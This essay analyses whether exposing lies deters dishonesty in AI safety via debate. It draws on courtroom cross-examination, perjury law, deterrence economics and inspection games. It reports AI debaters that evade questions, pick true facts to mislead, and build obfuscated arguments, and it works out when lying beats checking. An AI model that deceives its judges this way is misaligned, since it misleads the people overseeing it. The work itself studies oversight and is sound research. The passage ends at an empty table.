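# Whether exposing a caught lie deters dishonesty in courtroom advocacy and AI debate

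## The claim that a refuted lie loses, and its counterpart in court

AI safety via debate is a proposal for supervising AI systems that know more than the people in charge of them. Two AI systems argue about a question in front of a judge, usually a person who could not have worked out the answer alone, and the judge names a winner. The hope is that lying will be a bad strategy because the opponent will expose the lie and the liar will lose. Courts in common-law countries such as the United States and the United Kingdom have relied on a similar expectation for much longer. Each side questions the other's witnesses, and a witness who lies under oath risks being disbelieved and, in principle, imprisoned.

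A lie is a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes so that others will believe it. Whether the threat of exposure deters lying depends on how often lies are exposed and how much exposure harms the liar.

### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, describe the simplest version as a game in five steps:

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
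3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who wins.
5. The game is zero-sum: one debater's win is the other's loss, and each maximises its own probability of winning.

The judge follows an instruction in ordinary language, for example that the winner is the debater who "said the most useful true thing". Nothing else in the game rewards truth. The debaters learn by self-play, in which a model competes against a copy of itself and shifts towards whatever wins. Irving and Askell write in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that the debaters are "not motivated by truth separate from the human's judgments". After training, users need only the answers from step 2.

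The standard example is a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no reply, Bali wins. A debater who switches to another answer partway through, such as Hawaii, has conceded. The judge hears only a few remarks from an enormous tree of possible arguments, but if both debaters are strong, each has chosen its best line of argument, so the path they took is evidence about the rest of the tree. In an idealised mathematical version, a judge with modest computing power can settle a very large class of problems this way.

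All of this depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. They treat this as an empirical claim that could hold in one setting and fail in another. Where it holds, they hope that at every Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither player gains by changing only their own) both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They also hope that ordinary training methods can find something close to such an equilibrium and stay there, and that the resulting systems are about as capable as systems trained with no safety measures. Staying there could be the hard part, and they describe a possible cycle in which both debaters become honest and forget how to point out lies, then one goes back to lying and wins for a while.

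They also built a game for human players that shows the mechanism clearly. Two debaters can see a photograph of a cat, but the judge cannot. Alice says, truthfully, that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob has to defend "dog" and cannot concede this, so he says that the dog is playing in grass and the green is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each further lie has to fit more of the surrounding picture, until the two disagree about a single pixel, which Alice reveals to the judge.

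OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the company's announcement of the proposal, reports that the honest side tended to win in informal play. Players usually had to limit how fast the judge could ask for information, though, because people find it hard to invent a detailed lie quickly. An AI system may not have this difficulty, so some of the honest player's advantage may not carry over. The judge's access to a genuine pixel also matters. Irving and Askell point out that if two debaters see a coin toss and the judge can check nothing about it, they can't have a useful debate.

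### The caught-lie rule

Under the caught-lie rule, a debater shown to have lied loses the round, whatever the merit of the rest of its case. The 2018 proposal comes close to stating this rule. Irving and colleagues say that a debater need only point out a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments, however many the opponent has made. In competitive debating, by contrast, a speaker is penalized for each argument left unanswered. If every argument needed a reply, the debate would again have to cover the whole tree of arguments. Irving and colleagues expect some judges to find their approach unnatural. When Bob makes one emotionally convincing point and one weaker point, and Alice shows that the weaker one was misleading, the judge may still want to believe the convincing one. For cases that add up many pieces of weak evidence, they suggest that debaters state their confidence in each piece, so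 that an opponent can attack a weak piece only if the debater has overstated it.

They also suggest telling judges to punish misleading behaviour once the other player has exposed it, even if doing so leaves the original question unanswered.

The rule that a debater caught lying automatically loses comes from a later summary of the original proposal. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, an experiment with human debaters, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) describe the proposal as requiring judges to "automatically vote against" a debater caught in a lie. They add that if lies are easier to refute under optimal play, an optimal debater facing this rule never lies. They relaxed the rule for their own judges because even strong human debaters misread things and a judge cannot always settle whether a debater has lied.

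The 2018 advice covers much more than lies, since a flaw may be an honest mistake and misleading behaviour may consist of true statements. The automatic rule, read literally, covers only lies, so it requires a finding about what the debater believed. Such a finding is hard to make about an AI debater, which, as Irving and Askell note, might have no notion of truth separate from the answers people approve of. A judge who tries to apply the rule to such a system will probably end up punishing falsehoods regardless of their cause.

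Some later designs no longer focus on a single flaw. The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes a research agenda in which the judge weighs the entire argument. This should make the process less brittle, but it also makes some questions extremely resource-intensive or impossible to resolve.

### Witnesses, advocates and perjury

An American trial splits between witnesses and lawyers the work that one player does in a debate. Witnesses supply facts, and must swear or affirm to tell the truth before testifying. The Pennsylvania Code's *Rule 603. Oath or Affirmation to Testify Truthfully* (2013), which is identical to the federal rule, requires the oath to take a form that impresses this duty on the witness's conscience. Lawyers argue about what the testimony shows but do not testify. Under the Ninth Circuit's *1.10 What is Not Evidence*, a model jury instruction for federal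 courts in the western United States, nothing a lawyer says in argument is evidence, and jurors go by their own memory of the facts when it differs from the lawyer's.

Cross-examination is the nearest thing in court to refutation by an opponent. After a witness has answered the side that called them, the other side's lawyer asks questions to test the account. American law relies heavily on it. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a unanimous Supreme Court held that prosecution for perjury is not the main safeguard against bad testimony and that the questioner is responsible for asking precise questions. The Justice Department's *1753. Perjury Cases*, guidance for federal prosecutors, repeats the Court's view that a lawyer must recognise an evasion and "flush out the whole truth".

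Debate researchers later borrowed the device. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes work at OpenAI in late 2019 in which dishonest debaters dodged questions, pretended to misunderstand them, or claimed to have meant whatever suited them at the time. The researchers responded by letting a debater question several copies of its opponent that could not communicate with one another. A dishonest debater must then either settle every detail of its story in advance, which lets the other side attack the flaw, or risk its copies contradicting each other.

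Perjury is the crime of knowingly making a false and material statement under oath. According to the Congressional Research Service's *False Statements and Perjury* (2018), a prosecutor under the federal statute for court testimony must prove five things:

- The witness was under oath, or had signed a declaration under penalty of perjury.
- The statement came in a court or grand jury proceeding, or one ancillary to it.
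- The statement was false.
- The witness knew that it was false.
- The statement was material, meaning capable of influencing the decision. It need not have fooled anyone.

The maximum prison term is five years. An older, more general perjury statute also requires wilfulness, and the government must prove falsity by two witnesses or by one witness and corroborating circumstances. Another federal statute punishes false statements to the government even when they are not made under oath, but it exempts what parties and their lawyers present to the judge in a court case. A lawyer who misstates a fact in argument therefore commits neither perjury nor a violation of the general false-statement statute, although inducing a witness to commit perjury is a separate crime.

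A proven lie does not decide the verdict either. The Ninth Circuit's *1.14 Credibility of Witnesses* allows jurors to believe all, part or none of a witness's testimony. A juror who catches a witness in one lie may still believe the rest, a freedom the caught-lie rule denies the judge of a debate. The AI debater has no single counterpart in court. It asserts facts like a witness and argues to win like an advocate, but takes no oath.

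### Chosen and assigned sides

Irving and colleagues themselves note that a lawyer argues for the side that engaged them, while debaters in the 2018 game choose what to defend and may both defend the same answer. The game does not specifically reward fooling the judge, and the training does not explicitly aim at deception. The freedom to choose an answer matters a great deal for deterrence. A debater who expects the opponent to expose a false answer can give the true one at step 2. In an assigned-side debate, a debater given the false answer must defend it. Fear of exposure can still change how it argues, perhaps leading it to tell fewer outright lies and select facts more carefully.

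Experimenters have still mostly assigned sides. Irving and colleagues (2018) made one player honest and the other a liar. They reasoned that if the honest player beats every liar, honesty is the best strategy and training would lead to it. Michael and colleagues assigned sides to guarantee that one debater defended the correct answer and the other an incorrect one. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), the instructions forbid debaters to concede. These experiments measure how often the truth wins, not whether debaters who could choose a side would avoid the false answer. Inferring that from the win rate is reasonable only if debaters can tell in advance which answer is false.

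A penalty for lying may not stop a debater from defending a wrong answer. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) cautions that a debater assigned the true answer does not necessarily believe it. A debater sincerely convinced of a wrong answer could argue for it as effectively as its opponent argues for the right one. Such a debater is mistaken rather than lying, so the penalty gives it no reason to change its mind.

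### Lies, errors and misleading truths

The *Bronston* case helps separate three things that a judge can easily confuse. At a bankruptcy hearing, a lawyer asked Bronston whether he had a Swiss bank account, and he truthfully said no. The lawyer then asked whether he had ever had one. He had, but he answered that his company had once had one, which was also true. Had he said "never", knowing better, he would have lied. Bob's blade of grass is the equivalent in debate.

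An error is a false statement made by mistake. If Bronston had forgotten an old account and denied ever having it, his statement would have been false but not perjury, because the law excludes confusion, mistake and faulty memory. In the debates run by Michael and colleagues, an honest debater misread part of the science-fiction story and the judge voted for the wrong side. A judge who cannot see the story cannot easily tell a misreading from a lie.

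Bronston's answer was a misleading truth, meaning a literally true statement chosen or framed to produce a false belief. The Supreme Court threw out his conviction, holding that the perjury statute does not cover such answers even when the witness means to mislead.

The first experiment with AI debaters, part of the 2018 paper, relied on evidence of this kind. The judge was an image classifier that had to name a handwritten digit after seeing six of its pixels. One debater defended the right digit and the other a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels, all of them genuine. A debater who wanted a 5 to pass for a 6 would reveal pixels along the bottom curve, and the opponent would answer with pixels at the top right, where most 6s have none. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when given six random pixels and 88.9% of the time after a debate. In the other 11.1% of debates, the dishonest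 side won just by choosing which genuine pixels to reveal. When it did not have to name its digit in advance, the honest side's win rate fell to 74.4%, which supports the cross-examiner's habit of getting a witness to commit to an account early.

Verbal debates have the same problem. Barnes and colleagues often saw dishonest debaters break a physics question down in the wrong way and then make claims that were individually true. According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), even a correct verdict does not entirely remove the problem, because a debater can frame accurate evidence so that the judge answers the question correctly but still comes away with an interpretation the debater chose.

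### The four steps of exposure

For a lie to cost the liar anything, four things have to happen in order. Someone must notice the lie, someone must show that it is false, the judge must recognise that it is false, and a penalty must follow. Exposure means the whole sequence, and the chance of exposure, written *p*, is the probability that a given lie goes all the way through it:

*p* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄

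Each factor is the probability of one step, given that the earlier steps have happened. If every step works 80% of the time, *p* is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, and the liar escapes in about 59 cases out of 100. For *p* to reach 90%, each step would have to work about 97% of the time. Because *p* can never exceed the smallest factor, one weak step keeps it low even if the others are reliable.

The steps can fail separately. Irving and colleagues suggest giving each debater access to the other's internal computations, which they expect would make intentional lies "trivial to discover if not to refute". That would help a debater notice a lie but might not help it show that the lie is false. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) identifies the major obstacle for earlier debate theory as a dishonest argument that the opponent cannot efficiently refute. Recognition can also fail, because people tend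 to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. A debater much stronger than its opponent may also tell lies that the opponent cannot refute. AI debate has an advantage here because the same model can argue both sides, whereas in American criminal cases, as Michael and colleagues note, the prosecution often has more money and better access to the evidence.

The caught-lie rule directly affects only the fourth step. If judges always obey it, so that *p*₄ is 1, and the other three steps each still work 80% of the time, the chance of exposure rises from 41% to 51%.

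## How the incentive to lie depends on the chance of exposure

Whether a 51% chance of exposure deters a liar depends on what the liar could gain by lying and what it could achieve without lying. The standard way to weigh these comes from the economics of crime. Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968) assumes that people commit an offence when they expect more utility from it than from any other use of their time and resources. On this account, offenders differ from other people in their costs and benefits, not in their basic motives.

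If *U* is the utility of money, *Y* the offender's income including the gain from the crime, *f* the punishment expressed in money and *p* the chance of conviction, the offender's expected utility is

*p* × *U*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) × *U*(*Y*)

Raising either the chance of punishment, *p*, or the size of the penalty, *f*, lowers the incentive to offend. People who are indifferent to risk respond only to the product of the two, so a 10% chance of a £1,000 fine deters them as much as a 1% chance of a £10,000 fine. Catching offenders is expensive, so the cheapest policy towards such people is a very small chance of a very large penalty. In Becker's model, judges' frequent claim that certainty of punishment matters more than severity is true only of offenders who like risk.

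### One round of debate

Under the caught-lie rule the penalty is the loss of the round. Let *w* be the probability that a debater wins by arguing honestly, and *v* the probability that it wins with a lie that escapes exposure. An exposed liar always loses, so a liar's overall chance of winning is (1 − *p*)*v*. Lying pays when this is greater than *w*, which means when

*p* < 1 − *w*/*v*

If *w* is at least as large as *v*, lying does not pay even when nobody ever exposes it.

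If two equally good debaters both know the true answer, each wins half the time by being honest, so *w* = 0.5. If an unexposed lie would raise that to *v* = 0.8, lying improves a debater's chance of winning only while the chance of exposure is below 37.5%. If exposing the lie takes four steps that each succeed 80% of the time, the chance of exposure is 41%, just high enough to remove the incentive to lie.

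A debater defending a false answer might win only one round in ten by arguing honestly but six in ten with an unexposed lie. The threshold is then 0.83 (*w* = 0.1, *v* = 0.6). At a 41% chance of exposure, this debater wins about 35% of its rounds by lying, three and a half times as many as by arguing honestly. Each of the four steps would have to work about 96% of the time to deter it.

The debater with the weakest case is therefore the hardest to deter, because it has almost nothing to lose by risking the round. As *w* approaches zero, the threshold approaches 1, so only certain exposure would deter it. When sides are assigned, one debater is always in roughly this position. A debater that chooses its own answer can raise *w* by giving the true one, but only at the start. If it discovers halfway through that its answer is wrong, it faces much the same temptation to lie as a debater assigned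 to defend that answer.

The caught-lie rule does not punish misleading truths, so a debater should compare lying with its best alternative that contains no lie, which may still be misleading. If the debater with the weak case could win half its rounds by selecting true facts, lying would win more rounds only if the chance of exposure were below 1 − 0.5/0.6, or about 0.17. With a modest chance of exposure, the debater would then mislead the judge with true facts instead of lying.

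Irving and colleagues compared a losing debater to a Go player who is behind. The player may start a large fight that makes the expected final score worse but gives some chance of winning, because only winning counts. They expected losing debaters to take risks for the same reason. This could be useful if it leads a debater to search for a subtle argument that turns out to matter, but the debater could also take a risk by lying.

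One proposal is to replace the win or loss with a graded score between −1 and 1, and to give the opponent the negative of that score. Suppose a debater who argues honestly is certain to lose narrowly, with a score of −0.2. Lying has a 40% chance of raising the score to 0.3 and a 60% chance of lowering it to −1. If only winning counts, lying raises the debater's chance of winning from zero to 40%. Under graded scoring, lying lowers the debater's expected score from −0.2 to −0.48, so the debater does better by losing honestly. The drawback is that the judge must decide how much better one side was, which is harder than naming a winner.

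### Penalties beyond the lost round

A witness who commits perjury can lose much more than the case. Let *F* be a penalty imposed on top of the lost round, on a scale where winning a round is worth 1. A liar now expects (1 − *p*)*v* − *pF*, and lying pays when

*p* < (*v* − *w*)/(*v* + *F*)

With *F* = 1, exposure carries an added penalty equal to the value of a win. The chance of exposure needed to deter lying then falls from 0.375 to 0.17 for the debater with the good case and from 0.83 to 0.31 for the one with the weak case. The drop is larger in absolute terms for the weak debater because the penalty gives it something to lose, which benefits its opponent.

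Prosecutors rarely charge anyone with perjury, so *p* in court may be very low. At *p* = 1%, the penalty *F* would have to outweigh about 29 wins to deter the debater with the good case, and about 49 to deter the other. A prison sentence may well outweigh that many wins for a witness in a small civil claim, but this is less clear for a defendant who faces a longer sentence if convicted. For an AI debater, *F* would have to be an extra deduction from the training score after an exposed lie, because a penalty outside the score wouldn't affect training.

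Becker's reasoning would suggest raising the deduction for an exposed lie until even a tiny chance of exposure is enough to deter lying. That works only if the deduction never falls on honest debaters.

### When honest errors count as lies

Honest debaters misread evidence, and a judge may take the error for a lie. Let *e* be the probability that this happens to a debater who is trying to be honest. Under the caught-lie rule alone, honesty now wins with probability (1 − *e*)*w*, and lying pays when

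*p* < 1 − (1 − *e*)*w*/*v*

If *e* = 0.2, the threshold for the debater with the good case rises from 0.375 to 0.5. The threshold for the debater with the weak case rises only from 0.83 to 0.87, because that debater already had little chance of winning honestly.

An outside penalty now falls on both kinds of debater. Honesty is worth (1 − *e*)*w* − *eF*, and the threshold becomes

(*v* − (1 − *e*)*w* + *eF*)/(*v* + *F*)

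| Chance of exposure below which lying pays | Good case (*w* = 0.5, *v* = 0.8) | Weak case (*w* = 0.1, *v* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Lost round only | 0.375 | 0.83 |
| Outside penalty, *F* = 1 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Punished errors, *e* = 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Both | 0.33 | 0.45 |

The threshold never falls below *e*, however large *F* becomes. If judges punish 20% of honest debaters, no penalty can deter lying unless they punish more than 20% of liars. A very heavy penalty can therefore deter lying even if judges miss many lies, but not if they cannot tell lies from errors.

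The same relation holds in the economics of crime. In a model set out by Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, a person who is indifferent to risk refrains from stealing only if

penalty × (chance of punishment if guilty − chance of punishment if innocent) > gain

If courts punish 60% of the guilty and 20% of the innocent, only a penalty of more than £250 will deter a theft worth £100. Convicting one more innocent person in a hundred weakens deterrence as much as acquitting one more guilty person in a hundred. Rizzolli and Stanca trace this result to the economist Ivan Png in 1986. But they show that when people dislike risk, wrongful punishment weakens deterrence more than wrongful acquittal does, because an innocent person has no proceeds of crime to offset the loss. Their laboratory experiments also found that wrongful punishment had the larger effect.

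The equality does not hold in a debate where the only penalty is losing the round. An extra percentage point of exposure lowers a liar's expected payoff by a hundredth of *v*, while an extra point of punished errors lowers an honest debater's by a hundredth of *w*. Since *w* is smaller than *v*, missed lies weaken deterrence more than punished errors do. The two effects converge as *F* grows, because the lost round then matters less by comparison. Risk aversion should not matter much, at least for a debater trained purely to maximise its chance of winning.

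Rizzolli and Stanca also discuss an objection by the legal economist Henrik Lando, who argued in 2006 that wrongful convictions don't weaken deterrence when the court has mistaken the culprit's identity. Someone who might go to prison for a stranger's burglary runs that risk whether or not they commit burglaries themselves. This exception helps little in debate, where a judge who punishes an error is punishing a lie that nobody told, and the debater faces that risk because it chose to be honest.

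Rizzolli and Stanca note, citing earlier work, that punishing errors can also make people withdraw from useful activities. A debater can't withdraw from the debate, but it could make fewer definite claims, which would probably make debates less informative for the judge without making them more honest.

### An opponent who has to pay to check

So far *p* has been a fixed number, but in a real debate it depends partly on which statements the opponent decides to check. The political scientist George Tsebelis argued in 1989 that penalties have a completely different effect when the chance of being caught depends on an opponent's choices. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella can treat the chance of rain as fixed, but a driver deciding whether to speed faces police who respond to how much people speed. Tsebelis called confusing these two situations the Robinson Crusoe fallacy.

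His example became known as the inspection game. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) gives the usual version. A citizen gains from an undetected crime and loses if caught. An inspector loses something by inspecting but earns a reward for catching a criminal. The citizen chooses whether to commit a crime at the same time as the inspector chooses whether to inspect.

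In a debate, the opponent acts as the inspector. Suppose that checking lowers the opponent's payoff by *c*, where a win is worth 1, and exposes any lie. Each cell below gives the debater's payoff, then the opponent's.

| | Opponent checks | Opponent does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Debater lies | −*F*, 1 − *c* | *v*, 1 − *v* |
| Debater is honest | *w*, 1 − *w* − *c* | *w*, 1 − *w* |

If the debater never lied, checking would be wasted effort, so the opponent would stop, and the debater could then gain by lying. If the debater always lied, the opponent would always check, and the debater would do better to be honest. The only equilibrium is therefore mixed, meaning that each player chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other nothing to gain by changing.

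The opponent is indifferent when the expected gain from checking equals its cost. A check is worth *v* when the debater has lied, because it takes away the *v* chance of winning that the lie would have secured. The lying rate must therefore satisfy

lying rate × *v* = *c*, so lying rate = *c*/*v*

With *c* = 0.04 and *v* = 0.8, the debater lies in 5% of rounds. The debater is indifferent between lying and being honest when the checking rate equals the threshold found earlier, (*v* − *w*)/(*v* + *F*). With *w* = 0.5 and no outside penalty, the opponent checks 37.5% of rounds.

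Adding the penalty of *F* = 1 lowers the checking rate to about 17%, because the penalty provides some of the deterrence that checking provided before. The debater still lies in 5% of rounds, since *F* does not appear in the formula for lying. With less checking, lies get through in about 4.2% of rounds, up from 3.1%. The way to reduce lying in this game is to make checking easier, and halving *c* would halve the lying rate.

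The debater with the weak case looks less alarming here than before. With *v* = 0.6, it lies in 6.7% of rounds, hardly more than the debater with the good case, because the opponent now checks 83% of the time. This result depends heavily on checks always working. If a check exposes only 70% of lies, even constant checking cannot raise *p* to 0.83, and the debater with the weak case lies every time. The debater with the good case would still lie in only about 7% of rounds.

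The result also depends on other assumptions. The opponent must have no sign that a particular statement is suspicious when deciding whether to check it, each round must be independent of the others, and both players must know the payoffs. The opponent must also gain nothing from the penalty itself. Prison for a lying witness meets this last condition because the sentence does not benefit the other side, but a penalty in debate might benefit the opponent.

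Chiarini and Marzano (2016), in *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?*, show that the effect of a penalty depends on who receives it. In the tax game they analyse, the revenue agency keeps the fine, and a heavier fine reduces both evasion and auditing. The evasion rate equals the cost of an audit divided by the sum of the tax and fine the agency recovers. If an audit costs a tenth of the tax due, a fine equal to the tax gives an evasion rate of 5%, and a fine of three times the tax gives 2.5%.

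Debate could use the same arrangement by giving the opponent whatever is deducted from the liar, which would also keep the game zero-sum. The opponent would then gain *v* + *F* by exposing a lie, and with *F* = 1 the lying rate would fall from 5% to 2.2%. But a debater would also gain more from a false accusation that the judge believed, which would raise *e*.

Tsebelis's conclusion drew objections almost at once in *Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis, 1990). William Bianco argues that the game should be repeated, and Peter Ordeshook argues that it needs more than two players. Tsebelis defends his analysis against both. Repetition seems relevant to human witnesses and lawyers, who may care about their reputations. It is less clearly relevant to AI debate, where training may treat every round as a separate game.

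A more damaging objection, from Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?* (1992), is that the result fails if the enforcer moves first and sticks to its plan. An opponent that committed to checking 38% of rounds would make lying unprofitable for the debater with the good case, and with *F* = 1 it would need to check only about 17%. Penalties then matter a great deal, because they reduce how much checking the opponent must commit to. But the opponent would be checking an honest debater and finding nothing, so it would be tempted to stop. People running a training process can avoid this temptation by ordering checks on a fixed share of rounds themselves, if they can check without relying on the debaters.

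They also found that the result holds only when players choose among a few fixed options and the penalty changes by a small amount. But lies vary in degree, and a debater can exaggerate slightly instead of inventing a source. Tsebelis replied in 1993 with a model where even large changes in the penalty had no effect, and he attributed the disagreement to his critics' choice of payoff functions.

*Penalty and crime with lumpy choices* (Franckx, 2002) partly reconciles them. It models offenders who can break a rule to several different degrees and inspectors who cannot commit to an inspection rate in advance. The schedule of fines determines which degrees of violation an offender alternates between. Small changes in the fines affect only the inspection rate, while large enough changes move the offender to other degrees of violation. A debate with a heavy penalty for invented evidence and a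 light one for exaggeration might therefore lead to more exaggeration and no less lying overall.

Some later versions of the game restore an effect of punishment severity on offending. *Does Punishment Matter?*, which rebuilds the game using findings mainly from the United Kingdom, concludes that severity may affect offending but that rewards for obeying the law do so more reliably. Andreozzi (2004), in *Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime*, finds, however, that stronger incentives to enforce the law can increase offending when the inspector moves first. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, tested the original predictions in the laboratory.

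In Ishikawa and Fontanari's simulations, citizens and inspectors copy others who are doing better instead of calculating an equilibrium. In an infinitely large population, crime and inspection rise and fall around Tsebelis's equilibrium forever. In a finite population, one of the strategies eventually disappears by chance, and a high penalty makes it more likely to be crime. Penalties barely larger than the gain from crime also work well, and those in between work worst.

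When inspectors are extremely scarce, penalties make no difference and the result depends on how common crime was at the start. If crime is initially too rare for inspection to bring a net gain, everyone ends up a criminal, presumably because inspection dies out while crime is still rare. A strategy that disappears from the simulated population can never return, so the simulation is only a loose guide to the cycle of honesty and lying that Irving and colleagues feared in training, where a model may rediscover lying at any time.

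### A bond against false testimony

The calculations above all use a fixed penalty. Cooter and Emons (2000), in *Truth-Bonding and Other Truth-Revealing Mechanisms for Courts*, propose one that varies with the testimony. A witness would post a sum of money, the truth bond, and forfeit it if later evidence contradicted the testimony. The bond should be large enough that the expected loss at least equals what the witness could gain by slanting the testimony. It should also rise with the certainty the witness claims, because a confident statement usually sways a court more.

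In one example, a witness is unsure of something they saw that is bad for their interests, so the truthful report is "worse, uncertain". Later evidence will contradict a report of "worse" a third of the time and a report of "better" two thirds of the time.

| Testimony | Gain to witness | Chance of contradiction | Bond | Expected loss | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better, certain | 17 | 2/3 | 33 | 22 | −5 |
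| Worse, certain | 11 | 1/3 | 18 | 6 | 5 |
| Better, uncertain | 7 | 2/3 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Worse, uncertain (the truth) | 5 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

No false report earns more than the truth, and slightly larger bonds would make the truth strictly best. Claiming certainty about "worse" would bring the witness an extra 6, but the expected loss is also 6. The other bond has to be as high as 33 to stop a different witness, one who did see something favourable but wants to sound surer than they are. It therefore costs this witness far more than the lie is worth.

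Cooter and Emons point out that penalties for perjury vary little with the gain from lying or the chance of escape. A lying witness can lower the risk of prosecution by claiming to be unsure, and a truthful one can exaggerate their confidence without much fear of prosecution. The bond addresses both problems, and it would make the suggestion by Irving and colleagues that debaters state how confident they are in each piece of weak evidence somewhat more effective.

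The bond also removes the need to prove intent. Cooter and Emons argue that intent is so hard to prove in a perjury trial that only an extreme sentence could make up for the rarity of convictions. Under their scheme, the court decides only whether the testimony was wrong and "need not determine that testimony was dishonest", as they write in *Truth-Revealing Mechanisms for Courts* (2000), the formal version of the argument. With the same change, the judge of an AI debate would not have to decide what the debater believed.

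This convenience costs honest witnesses money. Suppose the witness did see something favourable, is unsure of it, and says so. The report is worth 7 and the bond is still 3. Cooter and Emons put the fair price of this bond at 1, the amount the other side expects to collect, so the honest witness forfeits the bond a third of the time. The other side pays that price to the court. If it paid the witness instead, the witness would lose nothing on average and have no reason to avoid slanting. Because the payment goes to the court, the honest witness's expected gain falls from 7 to 6.

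That is still more than the 5 available from falsely reporting "worse, uncertain", so honesty remains worthwhile. But the bond works only within a narrow range, from 3 to 6. If it is lower, a witness who saw something unfavourable gains by lying. If it is higher, a witness who saw something favourable does better by denying it, and above 21 would rather not make this statement at all. If later evidence contradicted honest and dishonest reports equally often, no bond could deter the liar without also giving the honest witness a reason to lie. The error risk *e* places the same limit on heavier penalties.

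To avoid frightening witnesses away, Cooter and Emons require that a witness's expected loss never exceed what the witness gains by testifying. A passer-by who saw a car crash but has no stake in the case should therefore face no sanction for a mistake. Any penalty would give a self-interested bystander a reason to stay away or, if compelled to appear, to sound less sure than they are. Some witnesses with a stake in the case would still stay away, because true testimony would hurt them and the court cannot compel them to appear. Cooter and Emons accept less testimony in exchange for better testimony.

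Setting the right bond requires knowing the witness's gain and the chance of contradiction. Cooter and Emons would have the two sides negotiate the bond, but they admit that the opposing side may demand too much, and they rely on the judge to recognise an unreasonable demand. Someone else might also secretly promise to repay the witness's losses. The bond covers only what the witness says, so it does not bring out facts that nobody asks about unless the witness also guarantees that nothing important is missing.

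Witnesses can also get around it by testifying vaguely. An economist who testifies that a company has no more than 20% of a market can always argue about what counts as the market. Cooter and Emons suggest asking instead whether at least half of industrial economists at major universities would reach the same conclusion from the same evidence, because the answer to that question is precise enough to be wrong.

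The most serious obstacle to using a bond in AI debate is the source of the contradicting evidence. In the basic model, evidence such as a photograph of the traffic light turns up after the testimony. Cooter and Emons warn that if the court's own finding decides whether the witness forfeits the bond, a witness with weak credentials may not dare to contradict one with strong credentials, even when telling the truth. In a debate there is often no later evidence, only the judge's opinion, so a bond would give debaters a reason to say what the judge is likely to believe.

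## Why some falsehoods are cheaper to make than to refute

In the inspection game, debaters lie more often when checking takes more effort. If the effort of a check outweighs the chance of winning that it can recover, the opponent never checks and the debater always lies. Some falsehoods take far more effort to check than others, and some can't be checked because there is nothing to check them against.

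### Three falsehoods in court

A lawyer can invent a court decision in a minute by making up the parties, the court and the page number. The other side can search a legal database and find within minutes that the case does not exist. Courts have sanctioned lawyers for citing invented cases. Misdescribing a real case is a little safer for the lawyer, because someone has to read the decision to notice.

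Even a quick check catches falsehoods only if someone runs it. *HalluCiteChecker* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) presents free software that compares the titles in a paper's reference list with databases of published research. It runs in seconds on a laptop, though it tests only whether a work exists, not whether it supports the claim. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) documents 100 invented citations in papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper, but the review process did not include systematic checks of citations. Many of the papers' authors may not have known that their writing software had made up a reference, in which case these were errors and not lies.

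A false denial of a private conversation is much harder to refute than to make. Suppose a manager tells an employee to destroy a file while they are alone, and later denies it under oath. The denial takes one word. The employee can contradict it, but without a recording or a message the court has only their conflicting testimony, and spending more money or time may not help.

Under the older federal perjury statute, the employee's testimony alone could not convict the manager. According to the Congressional Research Service, the newer statute for court testimony removes this limit. It also allows a conviction when a witness makes two irreconcilable statements under oath, without proof of which one is false. This second provision helps prosecutors only if the manager changes the story. Cooter and Emons write that perjury charges almost never follow when witnesses merely contradict each other.

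A slanted expert estimate can be checked, but the work is slow and technical. Suppose an accountant estimates ten years of lost profits for a business that made a profit of £1 million in the first year. If profits are assumed to grow by 2% a year, the total is about £11 million, and at 8% it is about £14.5 million. Changing the assumption takes seconds. Showing that 8% is unreasonable could take a rival expert weeks of work on the company's accounts and its market, and the judge may still see only two experts who disagree. That work is worth paying for in a claim of this size, but in a £20,000 dispute the other side might leave a slanted estimate unchallenged.

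The accountant may not be lying, either. Cooter and Emons point out that experts improve their prospects of future work by helping the side that hires them, but they also quote a British committee of jurists' observation that parties normally select experts already known to hold certain views. An expert who sincerely holds a convenient opinion has not lied, so the caught-lie rule does not apply. In AI debate, technical difficulty can even produce an obfuscated argument, a long argument for a false conclusion with a flaw that neither debater can locate.

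### Ten checks for forty claims

Even when each claim is easy to check, there can be too many to check them all. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) describes a search for invented references in more than 17,000 papers on language technology. At one conference, the average paper had 41 references. Checking every reference by hand was impractical, so the researchers used software to pick out suspicious ones and checked only those. Their count of invented references is therefore a lower bound.

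Suppose a debater makes 40 factual claims and the opponent has time to check ten, chosen at random. If one claim is false, the chance that the opponent checks it is 10/40, or 25%. If four are false, the chance that all four are among the 30 unchecked claims is

30/40 × 29/39 × 28/38 × 27/37 ≈ 0.30

so the opponent checks at least one of them 70% of the time.

| False claims among 40 | Chance that ten checks reach at least one | Average number left unchecked |
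|---|---|---|
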